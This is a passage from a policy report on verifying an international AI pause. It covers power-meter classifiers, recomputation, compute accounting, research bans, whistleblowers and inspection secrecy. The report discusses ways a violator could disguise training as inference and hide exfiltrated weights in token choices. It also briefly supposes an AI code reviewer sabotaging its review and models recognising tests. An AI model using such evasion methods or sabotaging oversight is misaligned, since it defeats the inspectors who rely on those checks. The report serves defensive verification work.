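The other three layers depend on people. Staff can report violations through a whistleblower programme, inspectors can interview employees, and rival governments can gather intelligence. Frontier models have needed large teams, with 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google's Gemini paper. These methods need little new technology, but it is unclear how often they would expose a small group chosen for its loyalty. They will also become less effective if AI systems take over more engineering.

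Combining the layers helps because they fail in different ways. Tampering with chips takes engineers, who might reveal it. A false record of a computing job may not match the electricity the site used. If three layers each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time.

Some of these layers could fail together, however. The same trusted computers would analyse data from both taps and sensors, so a flaw in them could weaken both layers. A government that barred inspectors, as Russia did under New START, would disable most of the system in a day. Foreign intelligence is the layer most likely to keep working without the host government's cooperation.

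### Reading a power meter

Several experiments in 2026 tested how much inspectors could learn from electricity use alone. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. The paper's classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before. Weight updates during training were particularly easy to recognise.

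They then changed the training program in four ways to make it look like inference. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from the other three but not from that one. The detectors caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises but did worse on the fourth, and a violator needs only one disguise that works.

Even 97% accuracy is too low for an inspector to act on a single reading, because a chip produces 17,280 five-second readings a day and a 3% error rate would misclassify about 520 of them. Inspectors would have to look for patterns that persist. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) does this with a statistical test that remains valid however often an inspector checks the data as it accumulates. Using a meter outside the chips, the test caught within a day most of the training runs hidden in declared inference. That result applies to synchronous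 training, where the chips update the model together.

A monitor can also be trained to recognise permitted work and flag everything else, so inspectors do not have to anticipate each way of disguising prohibited work. It would need good recordings of permitted work, and an operator could undermine it by supplying incomplete or corrupted ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) provides recordings from an H200 GPU for testing such checks, including recordings of training hidden in declared inference.

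The cheapest source of data is the readings that chips already report about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes this approach. An inspector would have to be sure that the operator had not altered the readings, and tampering is easier to rule out with a separate meter.

These results are promising, but they come from tests on one chip, and conditions would be very different in a building where a hostile state runs mixed work on thousands of them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computing a power reading could rule out in the worst case, and how further checks tighten that limit. A meter is probably most useful for helping inspectors choose which jobs to examine more closely.

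### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation gives stronger evidence about declared jobs. The inspector has a trusted machine repeat small parts of the work and compares the results with what the operator reported.

1. The operator keeps a record of each job. For training, this includes the starting weights, the code, the data and the copies of the model saved along the way, called checkpoints. For inference, it includes the model, the prompts, the answers and the random numbers used in choosing each word.
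2. The operator calculates a short digital fingerprint of each record and gives it to the inspector. Any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint, so the operator is now committed to it.
3. The inspector chooses records at random. This has to happen after the operator has handed over the fingerprints, or the operator could prepare honest records for the chosen jobs alone.
4. The operator loads the chosen records onto a machine that both sides trust, which checks them against the fingerprints.
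5. The machine repeats the work, for example by training from one checkpoint to the next or answering a prompt again. It then reports whether the results match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes strengthening the second step with taps on the line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves, so an operator could not omit traffic from its records without detection.

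If a share *p* of the records is false, *n* records chosen at random will include at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1% of records false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including one, as with the chip register. With 0.1% false, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 records for the same chance. They should also make longer jobs more likely to be selected, since 1% of the records could account for most of the computing.

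The formula assumes that the machine detects every false record whose calculation it repeats. If it detected only half of them, the chance of catching at least one with 300 samples would fall from 95% to 78%. Honest records can also fail, because the same calculation may give slightly different results on different hardware. If one honest record in a thousand failed, a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by accepting larger differences, but that also makes cheating easier.

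*DiFR* (2025) deals with this problem for inference. The inspector repeats the work with a reference version of the software and uses statistical tests to separate ordinary variation from real discrepancies. The main engineering difficulty is getting the operator's servers to record enough detail about how they chose each word. Because systems choose words in different ways, some would need their own version of the check.

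A false record can also pass the test. Baker and colleagues distinguish between showing that a declared job would produce the reported result and showing that the operator ran it. A dishonest operator might construct a false history for a model, join records from separate jobs, or submit code that only appears to do the training. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring randomly chosen starting weights and a random order for the data. They can also check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the examples most recently used to train it.

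Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it goes. This is common in reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly rely on, so the defence is weakest there.

### Accounting for the remaining time

Even if every record passes inspection, a site could still have run jobs that nobody recorded. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, which means comparing the chip time available at a site with the time the verified jobs needed. A large gap would suggest undeclared work.

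Inspectors cannot easily tell how long a job should have taken, because utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the chips and the software. If they assume that a job ran at 30% utilisation and it actually ran at 40%, a quarter of the time they attribute to it was available for something else. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume operators run their jobs efficiently. An honest operator with poor software might then be unable to explain all its chip time, so they also suggest giving such operators technical help.

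Even good accounting leaves a lot of capacity unexplained at the largest sites. Suppose verified jobs account for 95% of the time on 100,000 H100s. The other 5% equals 5,000 chips working full time, which at 40% utilisation would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about six days. A violator might struggle to combine short periods on different machines into one run, but inspectors could not rely on that. At a site with 1,000 chips, the same 5% would take more than a year and a half to reach the ceiling.

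### How good the checks would have to be

One demanding estimate is that checks on inference would slow training substantially only if they accounted for more than 95% of the computation, wiped the machines' memory every few minutes, or cut hidden communication to less than 0.01% of what the machines send out. The estimate assumes that the violator also has a small hidden site, with perhaps 5% of its chips, and uses declared chips for the parts of reinforcement learning that resemble inference.

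The first target follows from that assumption, because if less than 5% of the computing at declared sites is unexplained, the violator gains little beyond what its hidden chips already provide. Memory wipes would remove an unapproved model before anyone could use it. If inspectors limited each rack's connection to 100 kilobytes a second, even a three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load, far longer than the few minutes between wipes. The 0.01% target would leave too little room in the outputs to send useful training data back to the hidden site.

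Inspectors can calculate an upper limit on how much information such hidden messages can carry. When they repeat an inference job, they accept a token if the declared model could plausibly have produced it at that point. A choice between two acceptable tokens can carry one bit of a hidden message, and a choice among four can carry two. If only one token is acceptable, it can carry none. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds up these bits over the whole output to get the limit, and predicts that real leaks would be much smaller.

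If such checks left room for an average of 0.1 hidden bits per token, hidden messages could take up around 0.6% of the output's capacity, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. That share would be about 60 times the target.

None of the 2026 monitoring systems has been shown to meet any of the three targets. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognised the type of work on one chip with 97% accuracy, but that figure does not measure how much of a site's computing the declared work explains. After a memory wipe, inspectors would need proof that almost nothing survived. One approach is to fill the memory with known random data, leaving no space for anything else, and check that the machines can return it.

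The targets are rough, and further engineering might reach them. But they depend on training still needing far more communication than inference. Meeting one target might delay a violator by a year or more with current methods, but by much less if AI systems were rapidly inventing new methods.

### Using inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often make up for missing technology. In the simplest example, an inspector reads the code running on the chips. This requires no new device, but it exposes some of the operator's most valuable secrets.

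Inspectors could also use brief access to a site's code to make later checks less intrusive. They would read the code while the site ran its usual approved jobs, and measure the power draw and network traffic. Afterwards they would need only the measurements, and would ask to see the code again if these no longer matched the earlier ones. This is more reliable than a classifier trained elsewhere, because the examples come from the same machines and the inspectors know which job produced each one.

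Inspectors would need even less access to check limits on network links. Engineers would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow connections to everything outside it. Customers could still get text answers, but the pods could not easily share the adjustments to a model that a large training run produces. Inspectors would check the wiring and install cameras, without reading any code.

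A single pod could still break the MIRI draft's rules, because 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months. Link limits would therefore work better against frontier-scale runs than against runs just over the ceiling. They could also interfere with services that handle images or video, and better methods of distributed training could make them less effective.

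The table gives Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of feasibility and preparation time, along with the main obstacle to each method.

| Method | Feasibility and time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the chips | High, under 1 year | Also stops legitimate services |
| Registers of chip use | High, under 1 year | Someone still has to check the entries |
| Limits on links between pods | High, under 1 year | Better distributed training |
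| Power and network baselines from temporary code access | High, under 2 years | Needs new access whenever the work changes |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Secure monitoring processor attached to each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs new hardware in large numbers |

Two years on, researchers have prototypes for some of the harder methods, but these have not been shown to withstand an intelligence service's attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until there is much more research and adversarial testing. If a pause began soon, inspectors would have to depend mainly on reading code, limiting links and talking to staff. Governments unwilling to allow that much access would have to wait for the technology or accept weaker assurance.

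### Signs that the checks are failing

Unexplained gaps in monitoring are a warning sign. Large data centres have frequent faults, so an occasional outage proves little, but inspectors can calculate how much work the chips could have done while a meter or camera was off. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 69 hours to reach 10^24 operations. One six-hour gap is far too short for that, but twelve would be enough if the operator could save its progress between gaps. Inspectors should therefore add up the gaps over the year, and look more closely if they tend to fall at the same sites or just before a visit.

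Gaps in the records should be treated the same way. A missing checkpoint may be due to a storage fault, but it is more suspicious if the missing records cover the busiest hours, or if the operator can produce them only after learning which ones the inspector has chosen. Other warning signs are approved jobs that take longer than they should, power use that the declared work does not explain, and results that repeatedly fail to match. The declaration itself can also be suspicious, for example if an AI company claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulation.

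Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in increasingly severe steps. They could ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular job, then demand closer access to the machines involved. If doubt remained, they could ask for a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

Refusing access is more serious, because inspectors then have no way to settle their other doubts. A host may have an innocent reason, such as protecting an unrelated military project, but a violator could give the same reason. Nuclear inspectors treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. Otherwise, a government hiding a violation would do better to keep inspectors out than to let them find it.

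## Restricting research and checking that it has stopped

A limit on compute becomes less effective as researchers find ways to build more capable AI with less of it, however well inspectors count chips and check training runs. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a long pause effective. They worry about steady progress and sudden inventions, and also that an approach other than today's deep learning might need far less compute, in which case chip limits would hardly matter. They think methods could still improve a lot, because people learn from much less data than current models do.

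Other research would weaken the inspections. More efficient chips would let a hidden data centre use less electricity, and better methods for distributed training would let a developer spread the work over sites too small to notice.

### What the draft would ban

The MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
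- methods of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. This exception would be hard to apply, because research on an application can produce the general advances the treaty is meant to prevent. For example, a hospital team might invent a better training algorithm for a model that reads scans, and the algorithm might also work on language models.

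A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would decide such cases. It would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. It could also move these boundaries, though the United States or China could veto a change. The 30-day emergency power over the training limits also applies to the research boundaries. The draft has no grace period for work already under way, so a legal project could become a violation as soon as the boundaries move. It does require governments to set up a secure channel for people who make a restricted discovery by accident.

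Parties also may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. The list is long because a company in one country could hire a programmer in another to operate chips in a third. But it also means a lecturer could break the rules just by teaching.

### Looking for new methods in training runs

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 methods that could help governments check compliance or prevent violations. Scher does not try to settle which research a treaty should prohibit, and he warns that some methods are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

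One of the most valuable checks, in his view, is to review the code of training runs on monitored clusters. A violator could develop a new method on a few hidden chips but would probably need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors watch most of those. Inspectors would look for any relevant method in the code that was unknown before the treaty. If they found one, someone had probably done restricted research. An automated reviewer could report the violation without showing the rest of the code to foreigners.

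This check cannot detect new methods in a secret data centre. Inspectors would also need proof that the code they reviewed was the code that ran, and repeating a sample of the work would help with this. If an AI model did the reviewing, they would have to make sure that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the review.

Developers can also improve a model by giving it better training data. Inspectors would first have to confirm which data went into the model, and Scher says the methods for this need more research. Inspectors would also need a rule that separates prohibited improvements from ordinary editing. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it or the subjects it covers. Such limits are easier to check than a ban on "better data", but they would miss improvements that people made by hand.

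### When an AI model does the research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of that research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor finished models as well as the training of new ones.

Automated classifiers could check users' prompts and the models' answers for restricted research. Many AI companies already use them to detect other prohibited uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers every relevant chip would be very hard. Users could also disguise their work. Because a model needs few chips to run, even a small unmonitored cluster could let them evade the monitoring.

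Another option is to let chips run only approved models. To approve a model, inspectors would need to know that it cannot do restricted research, and no current test can establish that. Developers can try to remove this ability or train the model to refuse, but neither method is robust. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

Governments could also prevent new models from acquiring these skills. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and also capping the model's score on tests of AI research. These limits would not affect capable models that already exist, which is another reason to start a pause early.

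### Interviews and key staff

Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. That might protect the researcher from foreign pressure, but someone who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it in front of an official from that state.

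Inspectors could also track where these researchers work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Tracking could reveal that several experts had left their jobs for an unknown employer, but not what someone was working on at home. Tracking would work better if researchers had other acceptable jobs available. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work so they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

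Scher ranks his methods informally by cost and benefit. The table gives his view of several others.

| Method | What it could add | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of all code at AI companies | Finds restricted work before a large training run; his first choice for declared organisations | The reviewing model may make mistakes or be fooled |
| Registering research plans in advance | Prevents accidental violations and removes an excuse for deliberate ones | It is hard to predict where research will lead |
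| Signed statements from five or more employees | Cheap, and makes individuals responsible | Little use against a competent cheat |
| Testing models for unexplained gains | Useful when inspectors see little of the development | Models may recognise the tests, and secret models escape them |
| Polygraphs | May suggest whom to investigate further | Scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening |

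### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think a few hundred are critical. They base the estimate partly on the contributor lists of six leading models, which contain 2,708 names in total, and allow for companies that publish no such list. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for the number of relevant researchers.

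That figure is plausible for people who could advance the frontier today, but lists of contributors miss people who could have useful ideas but lacked access to a large cluster. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them, well within the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Over a pause lasting decades, the first list would also become outdated as new students learned the field.

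AI systems weaken the estimate further. If they can do most of the experiments, a less experienced person could direct work that now takes an expert team, and a violator could run as many copies of the systems as its chips allowed. A list of researchers would then be a poor guide to who could break the rules. But Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

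Smaller teams also have fewer members who might talk. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87% for a team of 200, 18% for a team of 20, and 5% for a team of five. The real chances would probably be lower, since a government would choose people it trusted.

### Whistleblowers

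Scher nevertheless puts whistleblowers first among his methods for finding covert projects. They need no new technology, intrude very little on others, and can reveal work inside military bases that inspectors may not enter. Some people on a secret project may also fear what they are building.

The MIRI draft protects anyone who gives credible information in good faith about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including hidden chips, prohibited research and false declarations. It covers employees, officials, contractors and suppliers. The protection also extends to relatives put at risk by the report. A witness does not have to prove the violation, but investigators would need details they could check, such as a building, dates, the type and number of chips, or a piece of code.

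The draft bars governments from dismissing, prosecuting or threatening a whistleblower, and confidentiality contracts cannot prevent a report. These promises offer little protection to a witness who accuses their own government, so the draft also requires parties to offer asylum to the witness and their family, with travel documents and help in leaving. Two US laws are precedents for this. One from 1949 let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and another from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. But asylum only helps people who can get out, and a government running a secret project could forbid its staff to travel or keep their families in the country.

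The draft could also expose witnesses. It requires the technical body to protect their identities, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives. If an American engineer reported a secret American project that only six people knew about, the report's contents alone could identify the engineer to the American government. A safer rule would withhold such reports from the accused government until the witness was out of its reach.

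Rewards might bring in more reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. It pays only when a case succeeds, which discourages false reports. A treaty violation might produce no fine to share, in which case governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues note that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

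The draft does not explain how officials would recognise false reports, whether from a mistaken employee, someone with a grudge or a rival government that wants inspectors inside a military site. One check would not be enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 reports arrive in a year and ten are true. A screening that keeps 90% of the true reports and rejects 95% of the false ones leaves nine true reports and about 50 false ones. A second, independent check that is equally accurate, perhaps against chip sales or electricity records, leaves about eight true and two or three false. The remaining ten or so reports would fit within the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year. People who were honestly mistaken should keep their protection, or others would wait until they were certain before reporting.

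### Secrecy law and free expression

A ban on publishing or teaching would be hardest to defend in the United States, where the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a scheme for keeping AI research secret would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher both support restricting dangerous AI, so their doubts about this method are more persuasive.

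The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". This category now covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them and the use of that material to generate energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private scientist who has never seen a government document.

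According to Mark and Scher, only one case has directly tested this doctrine against the First Amendment. In 1979 a magazine called The Progressive planned to print an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb. A federal district judge in Wisconsin blocked it, reasoning that a nuclear war could destroy everything, including free speech. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the doctrine, which remains law.

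The Supreme Court had been less willing to block publication in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when it let newspapers print a classified defence study. Mark and Scher take their test from that case, so the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. Officials could point to Hiroshima to argue that bomb designs were dangerous. A paper on a more efficient training algorithm might contribute to a disaster only years later, after many further steps, so the damage would not be immediate.

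Invention secrecy orders are a narrower precedent. Under a 1951 law, US agencies can bar people who apply for certain patents from publishing, disclosing or using their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. But the law covers only patent applications, so it would not apply to a researcher who posted a new method online without seeking a patent.

Licensing is more likely than secrecy to survive a legal challenge. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let a government require approval before a company releases a model, if the standards are clear, decisions are quick and the company can appeal to a judge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to listed terrorist groups, and did not demand proof of an imminent attack. But if courts decide that developing AI is a form of speech, they would be much more likely to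 strike down an outright ban on development than a licensing requirement. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because people write and discuss them, but not model weights. They base this partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about publishing encryption code, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

A treaty would not remove these problems, because the Constitution still applies to the laws that implement it. Congress would also have to pass a new law, since no US agency now has the power to classify AI research in general. If a court struck that law down, the United States could be in breach of the treaty even if its government wanted to comply.

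### Is a ban workable, and is it legitimate?

Much of the evidence for doubting that a ban would work comes from its supporters. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed. An important method can be short enough to remember, so people would still know it after their computers were seized. Nuclear secrecy had an advantage that AI secrecy would lack, because anyone who learned how to build a bomb still needed rare materials.

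Opponents can also object on principle that a research ban would punish people for work that harms nobody by itself, because of a forecast about what others might do with it. Officials could also use a ban to suppress legitimate science, which Scher lists among the main risks of his methods, along with political repression and excessive surveillance.

Supporters of restrictions argue that slowing research would help even if some of it continued. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big computing clusters to test them, and inspectors can monitor those clusters. Most researchers also want a legal career and funding. Scher guesses that criminalising the work would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress would probably fall less than effort, because thousands of researchers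 now duplicate one another's work and the best-funded secret projects would be the most likely to survive.

Secrecy has also delayed a capable rival. In 1940 physicists in the United States agreed not to publish a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and chose heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But the physicists in the United States were few and kept silent by choice, whereas leading AI methods are already public and many researchers would oppose the rules.

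A treaty could instead let people research and publish freely but ban the use of new methods in monitored training runs. This would avoid most of the conflict with free speech and still stop declared companies from using what others discovered. But anyone with hidden chips could use the published methods, and so could owners of the small clusters that the treaty doesn't restrict. Inspectors would also lose a clue, because a new method in a company's code would no longer suggest that someone had broken a research ban. In a pause of two or three years, avoiding censorship may be worth these drawbacks. They would be much greater in a pause of decades, because governments would have to keep lowering the compute limits and monitoring more people.

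### Signs of overreach and leakage

One sign of overreach would be a list of restricted topics that kept growing while the division rarely removed anything. Another would be medical or climate researchers waiting months for permission, or dropping projects because nobody would tell them whether the work was legal. Governments should be especially concerned if officials used the rules against people who study the flaws of existing models or criticise the treaty. Interviewers would also be overreaching if they asked about a researcher's politics or unrelated military work.

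Leakage might first show up in requests to approve a new training method. If a company already knows that the method works at a large scale, but nobody has registered the experiments needed to show this, inspectors should ask how the company found out. Restricted results might also appear online under false names, or several specialists in the same narrow field might stop publishing and change jobs within a few months. Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but inspectors should look more closely if the specialists' former employer is also renting chips through an unfamiliar company.

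## Letting inspectors in without giving away state secrets

Inspectors can check chips, training runs and research better when they see more, but a rival government can also learn more through its inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency-security trade-off and argues that it is the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the monitoring must not weaken the inspected state so much that its rival would gain by breaking the deal.

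### A minimum and a maximum for inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other inspects it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter cheating, and this minimum rises with how quickly the first state could arm and how much it would gain by doing so. There is also a maximum, because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Beyond some point, their government would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection will work, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

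In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, an honest pause was worth 4, an open race 2 and undetected cheating 5, so inspectors had to catch a cheat more than a third of the time. Suppose inspectors who see a share *a* of a country's computing catch cheating with probability *a*, and the secrets they bring home raise the value of an open race to 2 + 5*a* for their own government. That government will keep to the pause while *a* is below 40%, so access between 33% and 40% is enough to deter cheating without making a race more attractive than the pause. If the secrets made a race worth 2 + 8*a*, the maximum would fall to 25%, which is too little access to deter cheating, and no deal would be possible.

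If inspectors learned only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could let them go everywhere. But the model assumes that a cheating state makes only modest progress before its rival can react, and a government that copied a powerful new AI model before anyone responded would already have what it wanted.

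### Palaces, battleships and empty stores

States can avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy when they can check a limit from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s capped battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship's construction for years. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so France wanted inspectors on the ground. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

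Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty found a way to reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. It later proposed a sensor at a factory gate that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

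In the most troubling case, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI treaty that treated every refusal of access as proof of secret training could lead to the same mistake.

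Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests the trade-off is common, but we can't tell from three groups of cases how often it was decisive. They also argue that enough inspectors could have settled the question in Iraq, because American-led investigators did so after the invasion. But those investigators were working after the government had fallen, and treaty inspectors could not expect that.

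Other writers consider politics the bigger obstacle. A 1985 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI described the political problems of verification as the most serious, because a solved technical problem stays solved, while relations between states can collapse almost overnight. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington often overlooks violations to protect the negotiating process. On the general point about politics, Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. That does not answer NIPP, since a government that ignores a violation it has seen does not need more transparency. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also gives politics a role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader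 or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

An inspector checking a training run might ask about the chips, their connections, their workload and the code. The answers could harm several groups besides the company that owns the site.

| What the inspector might learn | What a rival could do with it | Who would be harmed |
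|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | The developer, and the public if the rival removed the safeguards |
| Training methods | Train better models with fewer chips | The developer, and other parties relying on the compute limit |
| Intelligence or military work | Work out what the host's agencies are studying and adapt to it | The host state, its soldiers and its sources |
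| Customers' prompts and files | Steal trade secrets or blackmail people | The customers |
| Power supply, layout and guards | Plan sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike | Staff, and everyone who relies on the site's services |
| Total chips and spare capacity | Estimate how fast the country could restart training | The host government in a crisis |

Baker and colleagues consider the location of a data centre much less sensitive than the work done there. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Weights and training methods are more sensitive, because a rival that stole them would gain the capability the treaty is meant to limit. Someone who steals a missile design still needs a factory, whereas a stolen model can run on chips the thief already owns. Weights are too large for an inspector to memorise, but an inspector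 might be able to memorise a training method.

Even harmless-looking data can reveal a lot over time. Daley warns that a series of routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Such leaks are hard to eliminate. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a cryptographic method for checking the answers of a commercial AI service without exposing the model, but it lists several things outsiders may still learn, including the timing of model updates, an upper limit on the model's size and a log of outages.

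*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because it may also improve espionage. Daley thinks this could become a vicious circle in AI. A host that fears what a rival's analysts could infer will provide less data. The rival then becomes less certain and demands more access, which increases the host's fears. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability.

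### Hiding the secret but answering the question

The least technical remedy is managed access, under which a host may shield sensitive items as long as it still answers the inspector's question. New START inspectors, for example, counted warheads that stayed covered. In a data centre, the host could turn off screens, hide customers' names and lead inspectors along an agreed route to count chips and check cables. Shielding leaves inspectors less sure that the host is complying, because a prohibited training run could be on the shielded machines. The host should therefore have to offer another way of checking whatever it hides, such as a power reading or a sealed network link.

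A measuring device that outputs only yes or no reveals much less. Each answer carries at most one bit, so a thousand answers carry at most 125 bytes, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. But twenty well-chosen questions can single out one of a million possibilities, enough to reveal a model's approximate size. The two sides would also have to agree on the questions in advance, which would make it easier for a cheat to prepare, and an inspector who got a strange result could not look further.

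More complicated tests need a computer that both sides trust. The host would load its code, data and model, the inspector would load the tests, and only a short result would come out. Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent chips, is meant to do this without a separate guarded building. Each party encrypts its information so that only an agreed program can read it, and the chip signs the result to show that the agreed program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the feature in a pilot with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues.

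Confidential computing was designed for customers who do not trust their cloud company. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the technology's guarantees hold as long as the company running the computer does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. Under a treaty, one government might have power over both. Washington could put pressure on an American data centre and Nvidia, and Beijing could do the same to a Chinese data centre and Huawei. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), finds that designers have also given up resistance to physical attack so that these systems stay fast. That may be acceptable when a reputable cloud company owns the building, but under a treaty the owner is the party suspected of cheating. Inspectors could not yet use confidential computing to verify a frontier training run in any case, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April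 2026 that the versions on AI chips did not support work spread over several chips.

Cryptographic commitments reveal even less at first, because inspectors receive only fingerprints of the host's records. But a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the work was legal, so a trusted machine still has to open and check some of the records, and the host has to store all of them until then.

Inspectors could also be allowed to see almost everything, but have to live and work at the site with no way to send out data. They would report only whether the site had complied, and guards would search them when they left. This would let experienced people follow up suspicious findings, which a device that outputs only yes or no cannot do. But inspectors could still remember a training method after their posting ended, and isolating them for years would make it hard to recruit good ones.

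Confining inspectors would achieve little if their organisation then passed on what they found. Scher and colleagues propose criminal penalties for staff who leak, but their draft also gives the United States and China all relevant monitoring data and inspection results, so the two main rivals would receive the information legally. A safer rule would give them the inspectors' conclusions first, and the evidence only in a dispute.

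### Whose machine is it?

Both sides must trust the same device because they fear opposite kinds of tampering. The host worries that the device will secretly send the host's code to the inspector, while the inspector worries that it will report a prohibited run as legal. The inspector therefore cannot rely on a device the host built, and one the inspector built could be a spying tool inside the host's most sensitive building. Two devices do not settle a dispute if each side believes only its own.

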